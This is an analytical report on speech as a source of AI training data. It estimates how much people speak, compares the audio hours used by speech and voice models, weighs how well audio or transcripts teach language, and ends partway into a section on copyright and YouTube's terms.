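Nearly all human speech is also lost. To estimate how much people talk, psychologists have asked volunteers to wear a small recorder. In a 2007 study of university students in the United States and Mexico, Mehl and colleagues set the recorder to switch on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes. From the words in these samples, they estimated that each person spoke an average of about 16,000 words per waking day. A larger follow-up in 2025, by Tidwell and colleagues, covered a much wider range of ages and found an average closer to 13,000.

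Neither study represents the whole world, but the lower figure is good enough for a rough total. About 7.5 billion people are old enough to talk fluently, so

7.5 billion people × 13,000 words ≈ 98 trillion words a day

That is about 120 trillion transcript tokens, or nearly 11 billion hours of continuous speech. In a little over four days, people say as many words as the indexed web contains. They match the speech on YouTube in about two hours, and the speech in every podcast in the feeds in 15 minutes.

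This total is also another check on the WhatsApp estimate. If the average voice message lasts between 14 and 143 seconds, these messages would make up between 0.3% and 2.6% of everything people say. The lower figure is easy to believe, but the upper one would mean that people speak about one word in every 40 into a single app, which is another reason to prefer a shorter average.

Developers can't transcribe conversations that nobody recorded, so the comparison doesn't show that speech could supply almost unlimited training data, as people sometimes suggest. Recording more conversations would require microphones in homes, workplaces and streets, and would mostly capture small talk. Even so, recording one conversation in a thousand would yield about 45 trillion tokens a year, more than YouTube, podcasts and the broadcast archives combined. The amount of recorded speech therefore depends partly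 on what people agree to record, and it could grow much faster than uploads to public sites have.

The table compares these sources. The podcast row uses the measured 6,000 words per episode. The broadcast and private rows are based on the assumption that speech fills half the time in broadcasts and all of it in private recordings.

| Source | Hours | Transcript tokens | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
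| Podcasts in public feeds | 111 million | 1.2 trillion | Anyone can download the audio |
| INA's radio and television collections | 27.5 million | 155 billion | Researchers and paying professionals |
| Broadcast archives worldwide (rough guess) | 370 million | 2 trillion | Varies by archive; some tapes not yet digital |
| WhatsApp voice messages | 10–100 billion a year | 110–1,140 trillion a year | Encrypted; only senders and recipients can play them |
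| WhatsApp calls, at the 2020 peak rate | 91 billion a year | 1,030 trillion a year | Encrypted, and mostly never recorded |
| Everything people say | 4 trillion a year | 45,000 trillion a year | Almost all unrecorded |

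## How many hours training sets contain

In December 2022, OpenAI described a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Three years later, Xiaomi described a voice model trained on more than 100 million. The two figures count different things, so they are a poor basis for predicting how soon developers would run through the several billion hours of recordings that anyone can play online. OpenAI's hours all came with transcripts from the internet, while Xiaomi used software to transcribe its recordings, which is much easier to do on a large scale.

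Training audio comes in four kinds:

- Weakly labelled audio has a transcript that someone put online and that nobody has checked.
- Pseudo-labelled audio has a transcript that another speech recogniser wrote.
- Unlabelled audio has no transcript, so the model learns from the sound alone.
- Synthetic audio is speech that a program generated from text.

Weakly labelled audio is the hardest kind to expand, because someone must have written down the words. Developers can expand the other kinds as fast as they can download recordings or run a synthesiser.

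### How OpenAI gathered 680,000 hours

Before Whisper, sets of transcribed speech were small. One well-known collection merged seven existing datasets and still held only 5,140 hours. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, built a set 130 times as large by taking audio that already had a transcript somewhere on the internet. Many of the transcripts were bad, so much of the work went into removing them:

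1. The team looked for signs that a machine had written the transcript, such as text entirely in capitals or without a single comma. A model that trains on such text can pick up the other machine's habits.
2. They checked that the audio and the transcript were in the same language and dropped the pairs that didn't match. The exception was foreign speech with an English transcript, which they kept to teach the model to translate.
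3. They removed transcripts that were nearly identical to others.
4. They cut the audio into 30-second pieces and kept some pieces without speech, so that the model would learn to recognise when nobody is talking.
5. They trained a first version of the model, looked for large sources on which it made many errors, and inspected those by hand. Some transcripts covered only part of the recording or had slipped out of step with it, and others were machine captions that the first check had missed.

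Of the 680,000 hours that remained, 125,000 were for translation and 117,000 were speech in 96 languages other than English. That leaves about 438,000 hours of English. Most of the other languages had less than 1,000 hours each.

### Training on audio that nobody transcribed

Google used much more audio, most of it without transcripts. *Google USM* (Zhang, Han et al., 2023) describes a speech recogniser that first trained on 12.1 million hours of unlabelled YouTube audio, learning to predict codes for hidden parts of each recording. It then learned to transcribe from 90,000 hours with transcripts from the videos' uploaders and 100,000 hours of English transcribed by an earlier Google model. On YouTube videos in 18 languages, it got about 19% of words wrong, compared with 28% for Whisper, though the test favoured Google's model because it had trained on YouTube.

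The figure of 12 million hours is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of the data. Zhang and colleagues write that they collected 3 million hours from "speech-heavy" videos and had about 1 million left after removing the parts without speech. They don't explain the difference between 1 million and 12 million. The passage may describe only the English part, since Google had already trained its BigSSL model on about 1 million hours in 2021.

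That passage also suggests that 40%, the middle estimate of how much of YouTube's running time is speech, is too high. If speech fills only a third of the running time of speech-heavy videos, its share of the whole site should be lower. A third of YouTube's 2.4 billion hours would be 800 million hours, or 9 trillion transcript tokens instead of 11 trillion. The gap is partly a difference in definition, because a speech detector may cut pauses that the rate of 150 words a minute already includes.

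For rarer languages, Google separately asked contractors and native speakers to look for videos in 513 languages that YouTube's software could not identify. They found 102,000 hours, about 200 per language and less than 1% of the total. Some languages have much more. The full collection has 2,175 hours of Hausa, almost 50 times as much as Adjovi and colleagues transcribed for their study of Hausa and Fongbe. A set can also cover many languages without being large. Meta's *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) describes a labelled set that is less than half the size of Whisper's non-English portion but covers 11 times as many languages.

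OpenAI turned to machine transcripts later in 2023. Its *whisper-large-v3* was trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by the previous version, large-v2, according to the model card. It made 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2. Machine transcripts thus made up four-fifths of the data, a year after Radford and colleagues had worked to keep them out, though OpenAI now knew which model had produced them. The card for a faster variant, *whisper large v3 turbo*, describes the data only as more than 5 million hours of "labeled data", which a reader could easily take to mean that people had labelled it.

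### From 13 million hours to 100 million

The voice models of 2025 relied almost entirely on machine transcripts. *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes about 13 million hours of raw audio from sources such as audiobooks, podcasts and interviews. The total includes music and background sound as well as speech. Moonshot transcribed only the English and Mandarin segments, and it does not give their combined length. It used Whisper large-v3 for the English. The Mandarin recogniser could not add punctuation, so Moonshot inserted a comma wherever the speaker paused for half a second to a second, and a full stop after longer pauses.

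The size of the training run supports the 13 million figure. Kimi-Audio trained on 585 billion audio tokens, at 12.5 tokens a second, in a single pass:

585 billion ÷ 12.5 ÷ 3,600 = 13 million hours

*MiMo-Audio* gives the size of the training data for Xiaomi's model as "over 100 million hours" in one place and "hundreds of millions of hours" in another. The model trained in two stages, on 1.4 trillion and then 2.4 trillion speech tokens. At 6.25 tokens a second, that is 62 million and then 107 million hours. The total is about 107 million different hours if the second stage reused the first stage's recordings, and 169 million if the stages shared none. "Hundreds of millions" therefore probably describes the raw audio before Xiaomi filtered it, and 100 million is the safer figure for what the model was trained on.

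Many developers publish less than this, even when they let anyone download the model. In *ConvexLLM*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked up the hours of training audio for ten such models. Three had no published total, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. The makers of MiniCPM-o 4.5, another Chinese model, said only that they used millions of hours. Alibaba's earlier Qwen2-Audio was trained on 520,000 hours, and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal on about 2 million.

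The leading closed developers disclose even less. OpenAI and Google gave figures for their speech recognisers, Whisper and USM, but not for the models behind the voice modes of ChatGPT and Gemini. The world's largest audio training set could well be unknown outside the company that holds it.

### What filtering did to a 3-million-hour pool

OpenAI never released Whisper's training data, so outsiders could not test how much the filtering had mattered. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) openly built a similar dataset, starting with 3 million hours of English audio and 17 million transcripts from the public internet. Cutting the recordings into segments left 2.4 million hours, and keeping only segments with both audio and transcript in English left 2.01 million.

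They then tested filters for transcript quality. For each filter, they trained the smallest version of their recogniser, with 39 million parameters, on the data that passed, and measured its word error rate on 14 sets of short clips.

| Filter, applied after the language check | Hours left | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.01 million | 37.2% |
| Remove transcripts mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 1.37 million | 32.4% |
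| Remove transcripts with repeated lines | 1.21 million | 22.7% |
| Remove repeated lines and capitals | 1.14 million | 21.9% |
| Remove repeated lines, capitals and lower case | 0.94 million | 22.6% |
| Remove transcripts that disagree with a machine transcript | 0.91 million | 20.7% |

Repeated lines, which are common in machine captions, were the most damaging single flaw. They misaligned the text with the audio, so the model learned to match words to the wrong moments. Filtering out lower-case transcripts as well discarded another 200,000 hours and made the model slightly worse, presumably because many of those transcripts were good.

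The last filter compares each transcript from the internet with a speech recogniser's transcript of the same audio, and discards the pairs that differ too much. It worked best, but it makes the distinction between weakly labelled and pseudo-labelled audio less clear, because which human transcripts are kept now depends on a recogniser's output.

The final set has about 1 million hours, a third of the original pool. That is slightly more than remained after the comparison filter alone, so Ngo and colleagues apparently applied that filter more leniently for the final set. Their medium-sized model trained on this data got 12.8% of words wrong on short clips, compared with 12.4% for the Whisper model of the same size.

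Adding more filtered data helped much less than the filtering itself. When the team trained a 74-million-parameter model on 1 million hours instead of 50,000, with the total amount of training unchanged, its error rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points on short clips and 0.6 on long recordings. Choosing the right half of the pool had cut the smaller model's error rate by more than 16 points. Filtering helped that smallest model most, on short clips, so larger models would probably gain less.

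The quality filters removed two-thirds of the hours because of their transcripts, so a developer who transcribes the audio again could use many of them. This is a major reason pseudo-labelled sets have grown much bigger than weakly labelled ones.

### A higher score from 271,000 hours

Voice models can do well on some tests with far fewer than 100 million hours of audio. ConvexLLM, which Hsu and colleagues released in October 2026, joins the part of an existing model, Whisper large-v3, that turns sound into lists of numbers with Qwen3.5-9B, an existing text model from Alibaba. A small connecting layer converts Whisper's output into blends of the codes that the text model already uses for written words.

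To get the parts working together, Hsu and colleagues used 32.5 million training examples of up to 30 seconds each:

32.5 million × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 271,000 hours

This is an upper limit, since many examples were shorter and some were text without any audio.

The table compares ConvexLLM with four of its competitors. VoiceBench consists of spoken questions and instructions, and MMAU tests understanding of speech, music and other sounds. The last column is the word error rate on clear recordings of people reading aloud.

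| Model | Audio hours | VoiceBench | MMAU | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvexLLM | up to 271,000 | 75.4 | 62.5 | 2.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | millions | 73.0 | 74.2 | 1.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 13 million | 70.3 | 66.2 | 1.4% |
| MiMo-Audio | over 100 million | 67.0 | 76.6 | 3.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 520,000 | 51.5 | 52.6 | 2.3% |

ConvexLLM beat MiMo-Audio on VoiceBench with less than 1/300 of the audio, but that ratio is misleading. ConvexLLM's 271,000 hours leave out the 5 million hours OpenAI used to train Whisper large-v3, which both ConvexLLM and Kimi-Audio started from. Including those hours brings ConvexLLM's total to 5.3 million and Kimi-Audio's to 18 million, which reduces the ratio between them from 48 to about 3.5.

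The result probably depends more on the text model than on the audio. VoiceBench relies heavily on knowledge and reasoning, and ConvexLLM had its biggest leads on those parts. Hsu and colleagues also built a smaller version around a text model with 2 billion parameters. It scored 60.4 on the spoken questions, while the original text model scored 60.6 when given the same questions as text. Swapping in a standard connecting layer lowered the spoken score by only 1.6 points. ConvexLLM scored 15 points higher than the smaller version, and most of that gap seems to come from its larger text model. Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio use older text models with 7 billion parameters.

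So a few hundred thousand hours can be enough to connect a good text model to a good pretrained audio encoder. Xiaomi's other 99 million hours may still have been useful, since MiMo-Audio scored 14 points higher than ConvexLLM on MMAU and can also speak, whereas ConvexLLM answers only in text. But MiMo-Audio also made the most transcription errors of the five models, which suggests that more hours don't improve everything.

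### How fast the sets have grown

The table lists the main published sets by date. A dash means the developer used little or none of that kind of audio, or didn't report it.

| Date | Model or dataset | Weakly labelled hours | Pseudo-labelled hours | Unlabelled hours | Synthetic hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | BigSSL (Google) | – | – | 1 million | – |
| December 2022 | Whisper | 680,000 | – | – | – |
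| March 2023 | USM (Google) | 90,000 | 100,000 | 12.1 million | – |
| November 2023 | Whisper large-v3 | 1 million | 4 million | – | – |
| November 2024 | Zeng and colleagues' voice model | – | – | 700,000 | 8.3 million |
| April 2025 | Kimi-Audio | – | up to 13 million | – | – |
| August 2025 | OLMoASR | 1 million | – | – | – |
| December 2025 | MiMo-Audio | – | over 100 million | – | – |

The amount of weakly labelled audio in training sets has barely grown since 2022. OLMoASR has more than twice as much English audio as the first Whisper set, but its total hours only match the weakly labelled audio OpenAI had in 2023. Nearly all the growth in training sets has come from audio that no person transcribed.

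The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. It comes from

growth per year = (later hours ÷ earlier hours)^(1 ÷ years between them)

Going from Whisper to MiMo-Audio gives a factor of 5.3 a year, but that compares weakly labelled audio with pseudo-labelled audio, and Whisper's set wasn't even the largest of its time. Better comparisons use the largest set of any kind at each date, with 100 million hours for MiMo-Audio:

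- From BigSSL, a hundredfold increase in four and a quarter years, or 3.0 times a year.
- From USM, an eightfold increase in two and three-quarter years, or 2.2 times a year.
- From Deep Speech 2, a recogniser that used 12,000 hours in 2015, an 8,300-fold increase in ten years, or 2.5 times a year.

The ten-year figure is the steadiest of the three and almost equals the 2.4-fold yearly growth of text training sets. All three figures use one company's number as their final point, and a larger unpublished set would raise them.

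### How long growth could continue

MiMo-Audio's training set contains 100 million hours, equal to nine-tenths of all the podcasts in public feeds and about 4% of YouTube's running time. Xiaomi used a speech detector to keep only the speech, so it is fairer to compare the set with the speech on YouTube. The set equals about a tenth of the middle estimate for that speech, which is 960 million hours.

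If the largest training set keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, it will close the tenfold gap and match all the speech on YouTube by the middle of 2028. At 2.2-fold a year it would do so in late 2028, and at 3.0-fold in early 2028. Adding other sources delays the date only slightly, as with text. YouTube, TikTok, podcasts and the world's broadcast archives might total 7.6 billion hours, including all the music and silence, and a set growing 2.5-fold a year would pass that in 2030.

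A large company would have enough computing power to process a billion hours of audio, but obtaining the recordings would be harder. Moonshot's cluster of 240 chips cleaned, split and transcribed about 200,000 hours a day, so the whole Kimi-Audio collection took roughly 65 days. Fourteen such clusters could process a billion hours in a year.

Developers may also stop collecting audio because they see too little benefit. When Radford and colleagues increased Whisper's training data from 54,000 hours to 681,000, the error rate in English fell only from 10.9% to 9.9%. In other languages it fell from 36.4% to 29.2%, so there is still a reason to collect more speech in those languages. But a billion hours looks hard to justify for English speech recognition. A developer who collects that much will probably want it to train a model that talks, or to use the transcribed words as text.

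Duplicates make all these comparisons uncertain, because published totals rarely show how many hours are unique. Many podcasts are also on YouTube, and some recordings appear in several datasets. Kimi-Audio's final training stage used Libriheavy, MLS, LibriSpeech and LibriTTS, which total 98,000 hours. All four come from LibriVox, a library of volunteer-recorded audiobooks, so many of the same readings are probably included more than once. The 100,000 pseudo-labelled hours in Google's USM come from its 12.1 million unlabelled ones, so adding the two figures counts those 100,000 hours twice.

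Radford and colleagues removed near-duplicate transcripts, as did Ngo and colleagues. Moonshot and Xiaomi describe their processing in some detail, but neither mentions removing duplicates. If half of MiMo-Audio's hours were repeats, the set would hold about 50 million different hours, and growth at 2.5 times a year could continue for nine months longer. Duplicates on YouTube would shorten that time, because they reduce the amount of new speech left to collect. If half of the speech there were also repeats, the two effects would cancel out.

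## How much a language model can learn from an hour of speech

At 360,000 audio tokens an hour, the 100 million hours of audio that Xiaomi used for MiMo-Audio would come to 36 trillion tokens, more than twice the number of text tokens Meta used for Llama 3. Transcribed, the same hours would come to about 1.1 trillion tokens, at 11,250 an hour. Neither count measures how much a model learns, which depends on how much of each hour is language, whether a model can learn language from sound, and how good transcripts are as training text.

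### Three measures of the same hour

| Measure | Per second | Per hour | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript tokens | 3.1 | 11,250 | Estimating how much text recordings could add |
| Audio tokens | 100 | 360,000 | Estimating the computing cost of training a voice model |
| Linguistic information | 39 bits | 140,000 bits | Comparing languages |

The audio figure comes from the codec that Manakul and colleagues used for the voice model SODA. It divides each second of sound into 12.5 slices and encodes each slice as eight tokens. One token mainly captures what the speaker said, and the other seven capture details of the voice and background.

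The audio takes 32 times as many tokens as the transcript, although both contain the same words. A factor of eight comes from using eight tokens for each slice of audio. The remaining factor of four arises because a word spoken at 150 words a minute lasts 0.4 seconds, or five slices, while its written form takes 1.25 tokens.

The third measure comes from linguistics. Coupé and colleagues (2019) had speakers of 17 languages read the same texts in translation. They multiplied syllables per second by the information in an average syllable, meaning how hard it is to predict from the syllable before it. The average was about 39 bits a second. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on working memory for language, gives a similar range of 35 to 40 bits a second. Languages spoken with faster syllables carry less information per syllable, so the information rate varies less than the speaking rate.

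SODA's codec produces 1,100 bits a second, of which linguistic information makes up about 3.5%. It outputs 100 audio tokens a second, and each is one of 2,048 codes, which takes 11 bits. A trained model can predict some of the non-linguistic information, but when SODA's test models reached a loss of 3.4 per token (4.9 bits), they still could not predict about 490 bits a second, 12 times the linguistic rate.

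The same reasoning changes the estimate of public audio in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*. Epoch AI divided a codec's bit rate by 16, but the codec spends most of its bits on sound. Dividing the linguistic rate by 16 instead gives

39 bits per second ÷ 16 bits per token ≈ 2.4 tokens per second

This is close to the three tokens a second in a transcript. The language in Epoch AI's 50 to 100 trillion audio tokens therefore amounts to 1.5 to 3 trillion transcript tokens, or 0.3% to 0.6% of the text on the indexed web.

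Even 39 bits a second overstates how much new information speech gives a model that already knows English, because it assumes a listener who guesses each syllable from only the one before it. A language model uses the whole conversation. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024) quotes a fit for written text in which an ideal model would still have a loss of 1.87 per token, or 2.7 bits. If transcripts are about as predictable as that text, even an ideal model could not predict about 30,000 bits of an hour of talk, which is less than four kilobytes.

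The rate also depends on the speaker. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* found that people using a second language speak more slowly and pronounce words more fully, so they convey much less information per second. An hour of English from someone who learned it as an adult may yield noticeably fewer than 11,250 tokens.

### Whether audio tokens teach language

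A model can learn English from sound alone, but very inefficiently. Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on 160,000 hours of English speech and no text. Their tokeniser, which discards most information about the speaker's voice, turned the recordings into 10.9 billion tokens, or about 68,000 an hour.

They compared these models with Pythia, a family of text models, on three tests. One asks which of two sentences is grammatical. The others ask which of two endings fits a story, where the wrong ending is either off-topic or on-topic but implausible. Scores rose with computing power C in proportion to C^γ, and the exponent γ was smaller for speech in every test. If a text model improves by a certain amount with k times the computation, a speech model needs

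k^(γ for text ÷ γ for speech)

times the computation to improve as much.

| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Increase that speech needs to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 1,400 times |
| Off-topic ending | 0.039 | 0.025 | 36 times |
| Implausible ending | 0.046 | 0.017 | 500 times |

Cuervo and Marxer summarise this as language skills growing up to three orders of magnitude more slowly from speech than from text. That figure applies to a tenfold increase in a text model's computation. To match the gain on the grammar test from a hundredfold increase, a speech model would need to increase its own computation almost 2 million times. They consider even these extrapolations optimistic, partly because scores level off as they approach the maximum.

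Cuervo and Marxer's best speech model scored 61% on grammar, compared with 80% for the largest Pythia model they used. Guessing would score 50%. One handicap was that the speech models could process only 2,050 tokens at once, which is less than two minutes of sound. The same number of transcript tokens would cover 11 minutes. Many audiobook plots are too long to fit in two minutes, so the researchers had a synthesiser read out simple short stories, which supplied 72,000 of the 160,000 hours. Models trained on these stories did better on the story tests than models trained on the same number of tokens from audiobooks.

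These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers usually combine speech with text. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) started from existing text models and trained them on speech, text and interleaved data in equal parts. With a budget of about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, its best model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 4.2 billion tokens. Cuervo and Marxer's formula gives an optimum of 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens for the same budget.

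Most of the model's language ability came from text, so the gain in what it learned from speech is smaller than it looks. The 7-billion-parameter model began as Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens of text, and the budget leaves out that computation. In a smaller version, interleaving began to improve the model's understanding of spoken stories after about 720 million tokens, which is enough to connect sounds to words already learned from text but far too little to learn English from scratch.

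Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, examined how the connection works inside such models. A model processes each token in a series of layers and makes its prediction after the last one. The researchers applied that final prediction step to the earlier layers to see which tokens each would predict. When a 3-billion-parameter model was given speech, the first few layers predicted audio tokens, most of the middle layers predicted written words, and the last few predicted audio tokens again. The model was in effect transcribing the speech internally, although nobody had trained it to transcribe.

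The internal text included words that were not in the recording. When the model processed a recording of "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" appeared in its middle layers. Across 282 such prompts, the correct answer was among the top ten candidates 42% of the time.

To find out what caused this, Sternberg and colleagues trained versions of the model in different ways and checked how often the word being spoken appeared among the top ten candidates. The rate was 49% for a version that started from a text model and trained on a mixture with one-third interleaved data. It fell to 4% without interleaved data and to 2% without the text model as a starting point. It was also below 3% when interleaved data made up five-sixths of the mixture, so the effect depends on how the model is trained. Models with more internal transcription also tended to score higher on spoken tests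 of factual knowledge. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a voice model answers spoken questions largely with knowledge from written text.

SODA's main versions lacked that head start, because Manakul and colleagues trained them from scratch. The largest has 4 billion parameters, and about nine-tenths of its training tokens were audio. It still chose the grammatical sentence only 52% of the time when the sentences were spoken, barely better than guessing, compared with 71% when they were written.

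The seven tokens per slice that describe the sound are part of the reason. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only on the token that captures the words scored 59% on spoken grammar, while one trained on all eight scored 51%. Both trained on 30 billion tokens, which is 667,000 hours at one token per slice but 83,000 hours at eight. The better model trained on eight times as much speech for the same computation, though much of it was repeated. This is a practical disadvantage of audio tokens even if the sound itself does no harm.

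SODA's scaling results also suggest that audio tokens carry little information. Manakul and colleagues trained 64 models with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations and found the best model size and amount of data for each budget:

- best number of parameters ∝ C^0.367
- best number of tokens ∝ C^0.579

A hundredfold increase in computation therefore calls for 14 times as many tokens but about five times as many parameters. The standard rule for text is ten times as many of each. Manakul and colleagues cite research on text models in which the need for data grew faster when each token carried less information. The exponents should add up to 1, because computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, but they add up to 0.95, so the fit is approximate.

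The 2025 interleaving study recommended allocating more of the budget to parameters and less to tokens, the opposite of the SODA result. The two results are compatible because SODA had to learn words and sounds from scratch, whereas the interleaved models only had to connect sounds to words they had already learned.

### Whether adding audio improves text scores

A developer who is short of text needs to know whether training on audio makes a model better at written tasks. In the most encouraging result, Aghajanyan and colleagues reported in 2023 that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text outperformed models trained on either alone. But Cuervo and Marxer point out that the study examined how prediction loss changes with scale, not how performance on language tasks changes.

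Later results are less encouraging. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni showed no measurable gain, and Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio performed slightly worse on text.

Another rough check is to compare two separate projects' scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens of FineWeb's filtered web pages, and it scored 48.2%. The SODA team trained a model of the same size on about 25 billion tokens of web text, 13 billion transcript tokens and more than 450 billion audio tokens, and it scored 44.5%. The teams used different web text and may have scored the test differently, so the four-point gap means little. But if audio were a good substitute for text, SODA's model should have scored much higher, because it trained on 18 times as many tokens.

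Starting from a text model helped SODA more than the audio did. The version that started from a text model led the version trained from scratch by 10.6 points on HellaSwag after about 21 billion tokens of training, and by 2.6 points after 500 billion. The version trained from scratch could have narrowed the gap because of its web text, its transcripts or its audio, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

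Text and audio can also compete for a limited computing budget. Manakul and colleagues trained small models on 10 billion tokens each and varied the share of web text from zero to half. Even a 2.5% share of text sharply improved the models' prediction of written text. Shares of up to 5% did not harm their prediction of audio, but larger shares did. None of these experiments tested the case of a developer who has spare computing power but no new text, and who must choose between training on audio and repeating text the model has already seen.

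### How good transcripts are as training text

The Common Pile is the best place to look for evidence because Kandpal and colleagues published how they weighted each of its 30 sources. Its YouTube transcripts total 4.7 billion tokens after filtering.

To set the weights, Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each large source for 28 billion tokens and compared the results. They tested only sources with more than 7 billion tokens, which would need fewer than four passes. YouTube would have needed six, so they did not test it. The team assumed that smaller sources were of high quality and planned to use each six times, but it used the YouTube transcripts only once. It also used Project Gutenberg, a library of old books with about 5 billion tokens, only once. This suggests that the team considered the transcripts less valuable than most small sources, although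 the paper gives the final weights but no score for YouTube.

At the end of training, the team switched to a selection of high-quality sources, including research papers, Wikipedia and openly licensed web pages, but not the YouTube transcripts. This is weak evidence against speech, because the team also left out the UK Hansard, which it had used six times in the main run.

About 87% of the YouTube transcript text passed the filters, compared with 22% of the openly licensed web text. But people had selected the YouTube channels by hand, and the web pages also had to pass a quality filter that the team did not apply to the transcripts.

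More transcripts might help with one weakness of the Common Pile. A model trained on the weighted collection scored 39.9% on HellaSwag, more than eight points below the FineWeb model, and also did worse on a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found HellaSwag scores depend heavily on material such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which their collection mostly lacks. Many people talk about these subjects on YouTube. Using the transcripts six times would have raised their share of the training mixture from 0.47% to about 2.8%, and comparing the two mixtures could have shown whether the increase helped.

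SODA offers a less direct test. An early version with 600 million parameters was trained on 500 billion tokens of YouTube speech and transcripts in eight languages, with no other text. It scored 26.2% on HellaSwag, where guessing would score 25%. A later version of the same size, trained on English recordings plus 5% web text, scored 35.8%. The web text probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the switch to English must have helped too.

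The format also put the transcripts at a disadvantage. Each piece of transcript sat next to its audio, and the model could process only 4,096 tokens at once, which is about 40 seconds of speech with roughly 125 tokens of text in separate pieces. A model trained on whole transcripts without the audio could process much more of an argument at once and would probably learn more from the same words.

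#### Repetition

Good transcripts are scarce in open collections, so developers may want to use them several times. Cuervo and Marxer use a formula from earlier research on text to estimate what the extra passes are worth:

effective tokens = U + U × r × (1 − e^(−R ÷ r))

The constant r measures how well data tolerates repetition. For text, r is 15.4, so eight passes over a dataset are worth about as much as one pass over 6.6 times as much unique data. For audio tokens, Cuervo and Marxer estimated r at 25, which raises that figure to 7.1. On this estimate, the eight passes that a medium-sized voice model would need over SODA's recordings would do little harm.

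#### Recognition errors and overlap with written text

A speech recogniser that gets 5% of words wrong makes about 450 mistakes in an hour of continuous speech. Mistakes in common words may not matter much, since those words appear correctly so often elsewhere in the training data, but a rare term may appear in only a few recordings, and the recogniser may get it wrong each time.

Errors also make it harder to detect speech that repeats written text. Audiobooks are the clearest example, because transcribing them would only reproduce books already available as text. They supplied most of the real speech that Cuervo and Marxer used. News bulletins and many lectures also follow a written script.

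Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. If a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong at random, the chance that it transcribes 20 words in a row correctly is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

A transcript of an audiobook would therefore share only about 36% of its sequences with the printed book, and the filter would keep both. Even a 1% error rate would leave only 82% of the sequences intact. Real errors tend to cluster, which leaves more sequences intact, but differences in punctuation and spelling leave fewer. A developer who relies on this kind of filter will probably overestimate how much new text the transcripts contain.

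### An experiment that would settle the question

A useful experiment would limit the training text and measure how well speech makes up for the shortage. Kandpal and colleagues' setup, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 28 billion tokens, would work well. The four models below would all use the same amount of computing power.

| Model | Unique data | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7 billion tokens of web text | 40 |
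| Text and transcripts | The same text plus 0.7 billion transcript tokens from 62,000 hours of speech | 20 of each |
| Text and audio | The same text plus the same 62,000 hours as audio tokens | 20 of the text, 5 of the audio |
| More text | 1.4 billion tokens of web text | 20 |

The repetition formula implies that the text-only model would have the equivalent of 10.6 billion fresh tokens and the model with more text would have 16.7 billion. That difference should be large enough to show up in test scores. If the model with transcripts matched the one with more text, a transcript token would be worth as much as a new token of web text. If it did no better than the text-only model, adding transcripts would be worth no more than training again on the same text.

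The audio model, used to test whether sound adds anything to the words, would need a codec that produces one token per slice, or 12.5 a second (45,000 an hour). At 100 tokens a second, half the training budget would be used up before the model had trained on two-thirds of the recordings.

The typed test questions should cover both factual knowledge and everyday situations, since transcripts may help with only one of them. Some questions should have answers that appear only in the recordings. The researchers would also need to remove recordings that repeat the web text, comparing meaning as well as exact wording.

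Training a fifth model could isolate the effect of recognition errors. A speech synthesiser would read the additional web text aloud, a recogniser would transcribe it, and the model would train on the transcript instead of the original. The content would be the same, so any drop in scores compared with the model trained on the original web text would come from the conversion. Synthetic voices are easier to transcribe than people in noisy rooms, so the researchers would need to add noise to get a realistic error rate.

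Each training run would take about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 200 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so a university group could afford to repeat the whole set several times. But results from small models may understate the value of transcripts, because larger models are better at learning from messy text. Running the comparison at two or three model sizes would show whether an hour of speech becomes more valuable as models grow.

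## Which recordings may be used for training

Anyone can play a lecture on YouTube for free. A developer who wants to download it, transcribe it and train a model on the words faces four separate legal barriers:

- Copyright usually protects both the recording and the words in it, though not the facts or ideas they express. A set of transcripts contains only the words, but the developer has to copy the recording to make them.
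- Platform terms are a contract between a website and its users. Normally only the website can enforce them, so a YouTuber can't sue a developer for breaking YouTube's terms.
- Anti-circumvention law prohibits people from bypassing certain technical protections. The American version is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998.
- Speakers have rights over their voices and personal data, and other people can't waive these for them. A podcaster who licenses a show doesn't thereby give anyone permission to clone a guest's voice.

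### YouTube's rules and Google's advantage

YouTube's terms prohibit downloading without its permission, as well as automated access by anyone except search engines. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, said in a discussion of OpenAI in April 2024 that the ban covered transcripts and pieces of video. He also said he had no direct knowledge of what OpenAI had done.

YouTube could have trouble enforcing its terms against a developer. It would have to show that the developer had agreed to them, and American courts sometimes refuse to enforce contract terms that duplicate copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claims against Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites, partly for the second reason.

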